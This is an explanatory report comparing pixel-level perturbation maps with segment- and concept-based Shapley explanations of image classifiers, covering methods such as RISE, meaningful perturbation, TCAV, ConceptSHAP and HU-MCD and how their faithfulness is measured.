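# Explaining image classifiers with segments and Shapley values instead of pixel perturbation maps

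## Background: what it means to explain one image classification

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. ImageNet, a photo collection used in much of the research, has a thousand classes, including goldfish and acoustic guitar. A common input size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The network passes these values through many layers of arithmetic to produce a raw number for each class, called a logit. A last step usually turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

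The class score is the number a classifier outputs for the class under discussion. Papers differ on whether they explain the logit or the probability. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses logits, which can be negative. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prefer the probability because it is bounded and easier to read. In this report, a class score is a probability unless a logit is specified.

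Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a husky standing on snow a score of 0.90 for the class "husky". Explaining this classification means finding which parts of the image produced that score. They could be the dog's head, its body, or the snow, since people often photograph huskies on snow. The explanation covers one class score for one picture, not the classifier's general accuracy or how training shaped its behavior. Elisha and colleagues also separate "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?", which is about the gap between two class scores. Fur texture may matter a great deal for telling two breeds apart but hardly at all for telling a dog from a cat. Most methods answer "Why husky?"

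Explaining a classification can help people notice when a classifier relies on the wrong feature. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which patches of each picture counted towards the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of the change may come from the same students looking at the pictures a second time, but the increase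 from 12 to 25 is large.

### Parts of a picture

Answering the question means giving each part of the picture a number for how much it contributed to the class score. That number is the part's attribution. The obvious way to get one is by perturbation: change or hide the part, run the classifier again, and record how the class score moves. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, treats this as a "what if" test, in which the altered picture stands for a world where that region was missing. Put flat grey over the snow, say, and the husky score falls from 0.90 to 0.60. (The numbers for the husky picture are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

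Covering the snow lowers the score by 0.30 when the whole dog is in view. If grey already covers the head, the score starts at 0.50, and covering the snow as well lowers it to 0.10, a fall of 0.40. The snow's effect depends on what else is visible, and neither number is its one true effect.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1951 as a fair way to divide what a team has earned together. To apply it to an image, we start with every part hidden and reveal the parts one at a time, repeating this for every possible order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the class score when that part is revealed.

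None of this settles what a "part" is. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) points out that changing the parts changes the players in the Shapley game, and so changes the explanation, even when the rule for sharing credit stays the same.

The smallest available unit is the pixel. A superpixel is a small patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *SLIC Superpixels* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2010) introduced what became a standard method. It describes each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position, and clusters pixels that are close on all five. The husky picture can be divided into 49 superpixels of roughly 1,024 pixels each, or 784 of roughly 64 each. The method doesn't take into account what the picture shows, so a pale ear may well end up in the same superpixel as the pale ground behind it.

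An object mask is a region that a trained segmentation model marks as an object or part of one. A click on the husky's nose might mean the nose, the head or the whole dog. The model in *Segment Anything* (2023) therefore returns several masks for a single click. The paper reports that three masks are enough for most cases, one each for the whole, a part and a subpart.

A segment is any region that an explanation treats as one unit, such as a superpixel or an object mask. Some papers call their segments "concepts", a word that also has a quite different meaning in this field. For the husky picture, the head, body and snow are enough. Making the ears a separate segment or keeping the dog whole would be equally valid, but would give different attributions.

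### Three demands, and a trap

In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) say that an explanation should be faithful, should be understandable to people, and should not take too much computation. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the classifier reached its score.

The choice of unit most affects the amount of computation, because every perturbation requires a run of the classifier. Three segments, each either visible or hidden, make 2³ = 8 pictures, and a laptop can try them all. With 49 superpixels there are about 560 trillion. With 50,176 pixels the number of combinations is more than 15,000 digits long, so any method that works on pixels has to sample or take shortcuts. The shortcuts have improved. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a Google network, using superpixels. In 2026 Prabhakaran and colleagues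 report an average of 0.13 seconds per ImageNet picture for their method, though on different networks and presumably much faster machines.

Explanations are also easier to understand when they have fewer units. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the classifier made it, even if they can see every weight. Three numbers labelled head, body and snow are few enough to state in one sentence.

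These demands conflict. Sun and colleagues note that an explanation that strictly mirrored the inside of the network might be too obscure to read. They also note that methods often save computation by explaining a smaller stand-in model, which may not behave like the original.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. It gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the program made that prediction. The judge might be better off with no explanation.

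Jacovi and Goldberg think people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure only plausibility. Testing whether people perform better with the explanation doesn't show that it is faithful either. Their counterexample is a text classifier with an explainer rigged to highlight random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon get better at spotting errors because the explanations for wrong answers look silly, even though every highlight is false.

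With images, people mostly misjudge explanations because they expect them to highlight the object. A heat map that highlights a husky's head looks right because a person would look there. But if the classifier relies on the snow, a faithful map highlights the ground and looks wrong. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) made this point in *RISE* with the example of a car on a road. Researchers at the time often graded a map by how well it matched a box that people had drawn around the object, so a map that correctly showed the classifier using the road would score lower.

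A region's effect on the classifier and its agreement with human judgment are related but different quantities. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), deleting the regions that people had marked as evidence for a label lowered the classifier's score far more than deleting random regions of the same area. But larger masks, up to one covering the entire image, could lower the score further while matching the human choice less well.

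Researchers can check faithfulness only indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about text models, observes that nobody can watch the decision process itself, so researchers use proxies. Each proxy has its own assumptions, and the results can vary from one task or model to another. Jacovi and Goldberg would also stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so they would ask how faithful it is, and on which inputs.

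### Insertion and deletion scores

For images, the usual proxy is a pair of numbers that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. They treat an explanation as a ranking of the image's parts. If it gives the head more credit than the snow, revealing the head should raise the class score faster than revealing the snow, and hiding the head should lower it faster. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still relies on this test, on the grounds that a heat map can look plausible without being faithful, and checking requires intervening on the image.

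The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in order of claimed importance, a fixed number at a time, running the classifier after each step. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the class score against the share of the picture restored, and a higher score is better. The deletion test starts from the intact picture and blanks out the most important pixels first. Its score is also the area under the curve, but a lower score is better because the class score should collapse early.

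Here is the husky picture in five steps of 20 percent each. One ranking starts with the dog's head and the other with the corners of the picture.

| Share revealed or hidden | Insertion, head first | Insertion, corners first | Deletion, head first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
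| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.69** | **0.33** | **0.25** |

The area comes from joining the points with straight lines. Each step is 0.2 wide, the two end points count half, and the points between them count in full. For the head-first insertion curve:

0.2 × (0.05/2 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.88 + 0.90/2) = 0.69

Both insertion curves begin at 0.05 and end at 0.90 because both start with the same blurred image and end with the same photograph. Any difference in score therefore comes from the order in which the units are revealed. When the units are segments, each step reveals or hides a whole segment, and the husky picture has three steps instead of five.

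For insertion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image because they found that pasting sharp-edged pieces onto a plain canvas can create evidence that was never in the picture. An oval piece, for example, may look like a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier fills in small blurred gaps from their surroundings. The result therefore depends on the fill (what replaces the hidden part), which is one of several known weaknesses of these scores.

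On ResNet-50, a standard network, the pixel maps of Petsiuk and colleagues scored 0.73 for insertion and 0.11 for deletion in 2018, slightly better on both than the superpixel method of Ribeiro and colleagues, at 0.69 and 0.12. Prabhakaran and colleagues use nested regions that are brighter or darker than their surroundings. In 2026 they reported 0.88 for insertion and 0.13 for deletion on ImageNet, averaged over three networks. Since the networks and fills differ between the 2018 and 2026 results, it is only safe to compare methods within a paper.

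Even within one paper, the deletion and insertion scores can rank the same method very differently. In the 2026 comparison, integrated gradients, a pixel method that adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one, has the second-best deletion score on ImageNet (0.14) and the worst insertion score (0.44). Quoting only one of these scores can therefore make the method look very good or very bad.

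### What the change of unit is supposed to buy

Neither score involves human readers, even though the main argument for segments is about them. Does using segments instead of pixels help people understand what the classifier did, and what are the drawbacks?

The early evidence is mixed. Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran a study with 43 people. Participants chose the most interpretable of three explanations shown side by side. They picked the one built from shapes 60 percent of the time and Grad-CAM, a blurry heat map computed from the network's internal activations, 15 percent of the time. In a separate task, they saw only what an explanation left visible and had to name the object. Grad-CAM did slightly better on this task, with 91.7 percent correct against 89.7 percent. The preference result measures plausibility, while the naming task tests whether a person can recognise the object from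 the visible pieces. It doesn't test whether they know what the classifier would do with a new picture.

Explaining a classification by regions loses detail. If the husky score depends on the eyes, an explanation in terms of head, body and snow credits the whole head, and a reader cannot tell that the ears and muzzle contributed nothing. Some features cannot be captured by regions at all, however small. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no list of present and absent patches can express what the classifier is using.

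## Explaining with pixels: how perturbation maps are made and why they are hard to read

A perturbation map is a heat map the same size as the picture, with a number for every pixel. Researchers make one by changing parts of the picture and measuring how the classifier's output changes, without having to choose regions in advance. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2019. They usually hide squares or soft-edged areas rather than single pixels, then spread the result over the pixels underneath. These areas are often larger than a dog's eye or nose.

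### Sliding a grey patch

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a network locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings. They covered part of the picture with a grey square, ran the classifier, recorded the probability of the correct class, then moved the square and repeated. Plotting each probability at the square's position gives a map with low values wherever the hidden part mattered.

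In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square covering part of the picture, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view. In a picture of a car, the strongest pattern in one of the network's late layers responded to the lettering on the car, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel, so the strongest internal activity alone would not have shown which part mattered most to the score.

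The size of the square determines how much detail the map can show. When Petsiuk and colleagues used this method for comparison in 2018, their square was 64 pixels wide and moved 8 pixels at a time. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the square has 21 positions across and 21 down, so the classifier runs 441 times. The finished map has 50,176 values, but they come from only 441 measurements, each of which applies to 4,096 pixels together.

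Smaller squares give sharper maps but take much more computation. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) moved a 10-by-10 window one pixel at a time, giving 46,225 positions on a picture of that size. They filled each window ten times with different plausible content, then scored each pixel by averaging over all the windows that covered it. One picture took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

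A sliding patch also covers only one place at a time. If a photograph contains two huskies and either is enough for a high score, covering one barely changes the score, and the map may be nearly blank.

### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced the fixed square with a mask of any shape. The mask gives each pixel a value between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (intact), and the aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

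class score of the masked picture + λ × total amount hidden

The first term rewards a mask that sharply lowers the score. The second penalises a mask that hides a large area, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. The result should be the smallest area that, when hidden, stops the network from recognising the object. An opposite version looks for the smallest area that keeps the score high when everything else is blurred. To find the mask, a program calculates how a slight change in each mask value would affect the sum, adjusts all the values, and repeats this 300 times.

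For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object by hand and found that the spoon did matter more. When they looked through ImageNet's chocolate sauce pictures, spoons seemed more common than jars. In a picture of a truck, they blurred the back bumper, which a competing method had highlighted, and the truck score rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

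But an optimised mask can also lower the score without hiding anything relevant. Neural networks give very wrong answers to certain patterns that almost never occur in photographs, and a search that can adjust every pixel of the mask separately tends to find them. The mask for a picture of a cup had intricate swirls along the rim. Another mask had sharp shapes in the sky and left the pole it should have removed. Both masks met the formula's goal by sharply lowering the score, but neither was a reliable map of the evidence.

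Fong and Vedaldi addressed this by restricting the patterns a mask could form. They optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it eightfold, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shifted the picture randomly by a few pixels so that the mask could not depend on exact alignment. To check the results, they simplified the finished masks and applied them to 5,000 pictures with blur, noise and a constant colour. Scores fell quickly with all three, so the masks were not only exploiting the network's response to blur. The restrictions also made the map less detailed. It now rests on 784 adjustable values, no more than the number of small superpixels in the finer division of the husky picture, and the smoothing made the method miss very small objects.

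Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, criticised the 2017 approach for adding together a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to say which is right. They instead fixed the area at 5 percent of the picture and searched for the smooth mask of that size that gave the highest class score. They repeated the search for 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, and took the smallest area that brought the score back to its original level. In a picture of a porcupine, showing about 15 percent of the image gave a higher score than showing all of it.

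"This 15 percent is enough" is much clearer than a heat map in arbitrary units, but it doesn't mean that every pixel inside the mask matters. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand to make it count pixels of certain colours, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered. The 2019 masks covered most of the relevant pixels but also many irrelevant ones.

### Averaging random masks

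RISE, the 2018 method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs only the network's outputs, whereas optimising a mask requires access to the inside of the network. RISE starts with a 7 by 7 grid and makes each cell visible or hidden with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the picture, with soft transitions between cells, and crops it at a random offset. Multiplying the picture by this mask turns the hidden parts black. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They avoided switching pixels on and off independently because that can cause the same erratic responses that spoiled the optimised masks, and because there would be far too many possible masks to sample well.

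The importance of a pixel λ is then

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

where N is the number of masks, I the picture, Mᵢ the i-th mask, f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) the class score of the picture seen through that mask, and Mᵢ(λ) how visible the pixel is in it. E[M] is the average visibility, here one half. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives the plain reading. Apart from the soft edges, S(λ) is the average class score over the masks in which the pixel is visible.

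Suppose that only the head and the snow in the husky picture affect the score. The score is 0.90 with both visible, 0.60 with only the head, 0.50 with only the snow, and 0.10 with neither. A pixel on the head gets the average of 0.90 and 0.60, which is 0.75. A pixel in the snow gets the average of 0.90 and 0.50, which is 0.70. A corner pixel with no effect gets the average of all four scores, which is 0.525 rather than zero. The values are also not shares of the class score. Most viewers never notice, because the colour scale usually runs from the lowest value in the map to the highest.

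RISE did better than the sliding patch on ResNet-50, where the patch scored 0.66 for insertion and 0.14 for deletion. But RISE maps can be noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues show cases where the maps highlight the background, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, nonetheless describes RISE maps as smooth, free of noise and more consistent with human explanations. The smoothness comes from enlarging a coarse grid, so the maps would look smooth even if the averages were badly wrong.

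### Why a single pixel is a poor unit

All of these methods avoid treating pixels one at a time. One good reason is that a pixel's neighbours carry nearly the same information. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, trained a network to fill in missing parts of pictures. It still produced plausible versions of the whole picture when 80 percent was hidden, leaving 39 of 196 square patches.

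In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in every ImageNet picture with the average colour and trained ResNet-50 from scratch on the results. The network reached 63.5 percent accuracy, against 76.7 percent on intact pictures. A network trained on intact pictures and tested on the damaged ones reached only 0.5 percent. The remaining pixels still held enough information to classify most pictures, but a network not trained on such pictures could not use it.

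Photographs contain redundancy, but that does not guarantee that a particular trained network will be unaffected by the loss of one pixel. Zintgraf and colleagues expected no effect when they removed single pixels and were surprised to find a measurable one. However, they could not make sense of the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the class, so they recommend larger windows.

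The other reason is arithmetic. Revealing the husky picture raises the class score from 0.05 to 0.90, which leaves 0.85 to share out. Split evenly over 50,176 pixels, that is about 0.000017 each. Suppose we estimate one pixel's share by comparing 4,000 randomly masked pictures in which it is visible with 4,000 in which it is hidden, and suppose the scores have a standard deviation of just 0.05. The sampling error of the difference is

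0.05 × √(2/4,000) ≈ 0.0011

or about 66 times the average share. A pixel with a hundred times the average would barely stand out. Shrinking the error to the size of the average share would take around 35 million runs. With 49 superpixels the average share is 0.017. Hiding large blocks makes the scores vary more, but even a standard deviation of 0.3 gives an error of only 0.0067.

Rankings of individual pixels have also done badly in retraining tests. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures. Removing the 70 percent of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, and then retraining, left accuracy unchanged. Two other pixel methods did no better. Removing the pixels ranked highest by methods with smooth maps did lower accuracy, and a fine-grained map performed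 as well as the best of these once it was smoothed. A likely explanation is that the neighbours of scattered deleted pixels still hold much of the same information, which is lost when a solid patch is deleted. Because the retrained network is not the one the maps were explaining, the test is better evidence of where information sits in the pictures than of what the original network used.

### What the reader has to supply

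A heat map doesn't show which pixels count as important until someone chooses a brightness cut-off, and the best cut-off varies a great deal between kinds of map. Fong and Vedaldi turned several kinds of map into boxes around objects and looked for the cut-off that worked best for each. On maps rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it was 0.05 for one gradient method and 0.30 for the sliding patch. They also tried keeping the brightest pixels until these held a fixed share of the map's total brightness. The best share was 10 percent for plain gradients and 95 percent for their own masks. A reader who uses the same cut-off for different kinds of map will therefore select far too much or far too little of the image. Fong and Vedaldi chose these cut-offs to match boxes drawn by people, not to show what the network used.

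The reader next has to decide where a bright area ends. A RISE cell is 32 pixels wide before smoothing, so a bright area over a husky's head fades out somewhere around the neck, and the reader cannot tell from the map whether the area includes the collar. The reader also has to name what the area shows. Fong and Vedaldi's mask is only a grid of numbers, and they supplied the word "spoon" for what they saw under it.

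The hardest part of reading a perturbation map is working out which property of the highlighted area mattered. Petsiuk and colleagues had a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 also found a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that black sheep may have been rare in the training pictures. That is a sensible guess, but the same map would fit a network that was reacting to the animal's pose or the shape of its face. To find out, someone would have to recolour the sheep and run the classifier again. Zintgraf and colleagues faced the same problem with a cockatoo, whose face counted for the class and whose body counted partly against it. They supposed that the network treated the body as evidence for its second choice, white wolf.

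The reader also has to find out whether a map explains why the classifier chose "husky" or why it chose "husky" rather than "Shih-tzu". Elisha and colleagues point out that the map itself doesn't show which.

Segments reduce this work because their boundaries are explicit, each has a single number, and an object mask usually has an obvious name. But like the heat map, they don't show which property of a region mattered to the classifier. A score of 0.40 for "black sheep" could reflect the sheep's colour or its shape.

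### What fine maps can show

The best argument for pixel maps is that nobody has to guess the right regions beforehand. Petsiuk and colleagues object to superpixels because they may not match the regions the network uses, and no later step can correct a mismatch. When Fong and colleagues kept only 5 percent of a picture visible, the masks preserved the fret board of a banjo and the tusk of an elephant. At 20 percent, they included much more of the object. Dividing the picture into "elephant" and "background" would have hidden the tusk's role. A modern segmentation model can probably outline a tusk, but only if someone thinks to request it.

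*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the patch study, found that very small windows show the outlines of objects clearly. A segment explanation cannot show an outline, because an outline is a thin line between two segments. It also cannot isolate texture that covers half an animal's flank, or a scratch or printed mark a few pixels wide. Any segment large enough to be worth naming will mix such a mark with its surroundings.

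Dense maps also let researchers test ideas they had not planned for. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet, so they compared the map values at the eyes and feet in 3,558 pictures where those positions were already marked. Eyes mattered more on average in all 76 animal classes, by a wide margin for tigers and a slim one for bison. With segments, they would first have had to cut out the eyes and feet in every picture.

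Only some pixel maps have these strengths. A 7-by-7 grid cannot isolate a scratch, however many pixels the final image has. Very small windows can, but the map then takes a long time to compute and its signs are unreadable.

### Pixel maps in 2025 and 2026

Pixel maps are still widely used, and recent work tries to improve them in several ways. Elisha and colleagues propose deciding what question a map should answer before making or evaluating it. For a map that contrasts two classes, they black out the highlighted pixels in steps of 10 percent and track the difference between the two class scores, whereas the usual deletion test tracks only one score.

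In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) change the classifier to get cleaner gradient maps, which show how strongly the score would react to a tiny change in each pixel and are often speckled. They trained the network on pictures altered to mislead it and smoothed one of its early layers. The resulting maps were sparser and steadier, and 65 participants rated them as more trustworthy. The maps did no worse on the paper's measure of faithfulness, but the classifier's accuracy on ImageNette, a small set of ImageNet classes, fell from 96.3 to 66.6 percent. Nearly all of that drop came from training on the altered pictures. The method is of little help to anyone who has to explain a classifier already in use, because its maps explain a different and less accurate one.

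Gu and colleagues have largely abandoned pixels. They consider RISE and optimised masks only moderately faithful, and search over 64 superpixels for a small set that keeps the score high. Their program tries many sets of a fixed size, keeps the best, and samples new ones that resemble them. The output is a short list of regions instead of a heat map. They also applied the method to two models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes report objects that are not there. Changing the picture once, using the selected regions, corrected 94 percent of the test cases for one model and 96 percent for the other. The search includes or excludes each superpixel as a whole, so the result depends on where the superpixel borders fall.

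## Deciding what counts as a concept

Researchers use the word "concept" for two different things. A region concept is a meaningful area in one image, such as a husky's head. An activation concept is a pattern that recurs across images in the classifier's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes on. If photographs with pointed ears tend to produce a similar pattern, that pattern is an activation concept, even if nobody has outlined the ears.

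In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun and colleagues use regions of an image as concepts. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts their method with most other work on concepts, which looks for patterns shared by many images. Region concepts support claims about one photograph, such as "the head contributed 0.40 to this score", while shared patterns support claims about the classifier, such as "this classifier has an internal pattern for snow, and its husky score depends on it".

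The usual argument for activation concepts is that a highlighted area doesn't show which property mattered (the black sheep problem). Puścian (2026) makes this objection to heat maps, and *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) warns that people are prone to confirmation bias when they group highlighted areas into common features themselves.

### Concepts as directions inside the network

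*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and trains a simple linear model to tell the classifier's activations for the two sets apart. The weights of that model form a concept activation vector, which is the direction in which activations become more stripe-like. TCAV then measures the share of pictures in one class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the vector would raise the class score. The concept doesn't have to be one of the labels used to train the classifier.

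A concept vector isn't tied to a region of the image, so it can represent concepts that no region can. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" affected a classifier's score for "doctor", and notes that a concept may be encoded across the whole image. It would be reasonable to use TCAV to test the effect of the sepia tint that Ribeiro and colleagues' superpixel explanations could not capture.

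But somebody has to think of the concept first. ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), from 2019, removed that step. As Grobrügge and colleagues describe it, ACE cuts a class's images into superpixels, groups those with similar activations, and gives each group a TCAV score. To run a superpixel through the network, ACE crops it, pads it with an average colour and stretches it to the full input size. As a result, a small eye and a large wheel end up the same size, and the padding can change the activations.

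CRAFT (2023) uses square patches, which still need rescaling but not padding. It describes each patch's activations as a sum of a few recurring, non-negative patterns, and ranks the patterns by how much the output varies when their strengths vary. Grobrügge and colleagues criticise it for not measuring how much of the classifier's decision the patterns leave out.

### Shapley values over concepts

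In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Yeh, Kim and colleagues point out that a user could find ten concepts with high TCAV scores and still have very little of what the classifier needs to reach its answers. They therefore propose a measure of whether the concepts are enough by themselves.

Their procedure compares the activations of each part of a picture with each concept vector and keeps only the resulting similarity scores. A small added network tries to rebuild the original activations from those scores, and the rest of the classifier runs on the rebuilt version. Then

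completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full classifier − accuracy of guessing)

One test set has 50 kinds of animal, so guessing is right about 2 percent of the time, while the full classifier is right 90 percent of the time. If the concept scores alone gave a hypothetical 75 percent, completeness would be (0.75 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.83.

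ConceptSHAP divides this completeness among the concepts. A concept's ConceptSHAP value is the average increase in completeness when it is added, taken over every order in which the concepts can be added. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever an odd number of three independent features is present. Knowing only two of the features is no better than guessing, so every incomplete set has a completeness of zero. The full set has a completeness of one, which is split equally among the three concepts. TCAV may miss all three because it measures the effect of a small step in one direction, and the effect of each feature reverses depending on the other two.

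This is the same arithmetic as sharing a class score among the head, body and snow, but it answers a different question.

| | Regions of one picture | ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| **Players** | Head, body and snow in this photograph | Vectors in the classifier's activations |
| **Leaving a player out** | Hide its pixels and run the classifier again | Withhold its scores when rebuilding the activations |
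| **What the players share** | The change in one class score | Completeness over a whole set of pictures |
| **Result** | A number per region, for this picture | A number per concept, for the classifier or one class |

A concept can have the highest ConceptSHAP value for a class and still be absent from the photograph being explained. In the animal pictures, Yeh and colleagues found a grass texture that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. That is useful to know about the classifier, but it doesn't explain why a photograph of a rabbit on a kitchen floor got its score.

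Another test of the method used generated pictures for which the right answer was known. The pictures contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours, but the labels depended on only five of the shapes. People looked at the picture patches closest to each discovered concept and named the shape the patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.0 with ACE. This was an easy case, because the shapes were distinct objects and the classifier was almost perfect.

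Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise*, objected to giving a concept one score for a whole class. A steering wheel would then count equally in every photograph of a car, including those where it is out of sight. Their method, CONE-SHAP, groups superpixels as ACE does, but treats the superpixels of a single picture as the players and divides the logit among them. To save computation, it assumes that a superpixel interacts only with those that touch it or belong to the same group, and it samples five of these. A concept's score for the class is the average over all the superpixels in its group. For jeeps, the front window was the most important concept in one picture and was not visible in another.

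On 20 ImageNet classes, removing the five concepts that CONE-SHAP ranked highest cut the classifier's accuracy to 4.7 percent, against 17.9 percent with ACE's ranking. Ranking concepts by hiding each superpixel once and averaging the drops cut it to 8.4 percent. Most of the gain over ACE therefore came from testing regions in actual pictures, and the Shapley calculation added the rest. Li and colleagues left ConceptSHAP out of the comparison, wrongly stating that it relies on human-labelled concepts. Yeh and colleagues' method discovers its concepts without labels. Li and colleagues also call their maps more human-friendly than pixel maps, but they support this with example pictures and computed scores rather than tests on readers.

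### Joining regions to activations

HU-MCD, proposed by Grobrügge and colleagues, starts from segments a person would recognise and groups those the classifier treats alike. Segment Anything divides 400 pictures of a class into object segments, and HU-MCD keeps the finest division, ignoring segments that cover less than 1 percent of the picture. The classifier processes each segment without any fill in the hidden parts of the picture. After the first layer, HU-MCD discards activations that depend only on those hidden parts, almost as if the network could take irregularly shaped input. It then clusters the segments by their activations. According to the supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, a cluster counts as a concept if it has more than 50 segments.

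Each concept covers several directions in the activations rather than one, and a leftover part holds everything outside the concepts. In the networks they study, the logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so it splits exactly:

logit = part from concept 1 + … + part from concept m + leftover part

This equation holds however bad the concepts are, because the leftover part contains whatever they miss. The useful information is the size of that part. In the paper's illustration, completeness is 0.66 (measured here on the classifier's weights for a class, not its accuracy), so about a third lies outside any concept.

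One of the concepts for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, presumably because people hold up the frogs they photograph. Segment Anything outlined the hands along with everything else, and they recurred often enough to form a cluster, so nobody had to suspect them in advance.

In a study with 41 people, participants saw a highlighted region and picked which of five groups of example regions it belonged to. They were right 70 percent of the time with HU-MCD, 43 percent with ACE and 31 percent with MCD, which HU-MCD builds on. Guessing would give 20 percent. The task shows that the groups look coherent to people, but it didn't require participants to predict what the classifier would do.

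*ConceptScope* (2025) objects that HU-MCD finds only coarse concepts, such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", and has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes. Its rival method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active patterns from a large set. These patterns distinguished military aircraft from commercial ones and landing from flying, although an outline around an airplane is much the same in all four cases.

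#### ConEx: from words to masks to vectors

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) first uses GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to list visual attributes of each class. For golden retrievers, the list included floppy ears, a black nose, wavy fur and a friendly expression. Grounded SAM, which combines Segment Anything with a detector that finds what a phrase describes, then masks each attribute wherever it detects it in the class's pictures. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15 percent of the pictures and whose masks sufficiently overlap the object. On ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

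The next step turns each attribute into an activation concept. ConEx takes 100 masked regions that show the attribute and 100 that show other attributes, runs them through the classifier, and subtracts one average from the other:

concept vector = mean activations with the attribute − mean activations without it

If a unit averages 0.8 for floppy ears and 0.2 for everything else, it gets a weight of 0.6 in the vector. A unit that averages 0.3 for both gets a weight of zero. Unlike TCAV, this method doesn't require training a linear model, and it is less affected by a few odd examples. Vectors built from masked regions matched their intended concept better than vectors built from whole pictures, with an average similarity of 0.68 versus 0.59.

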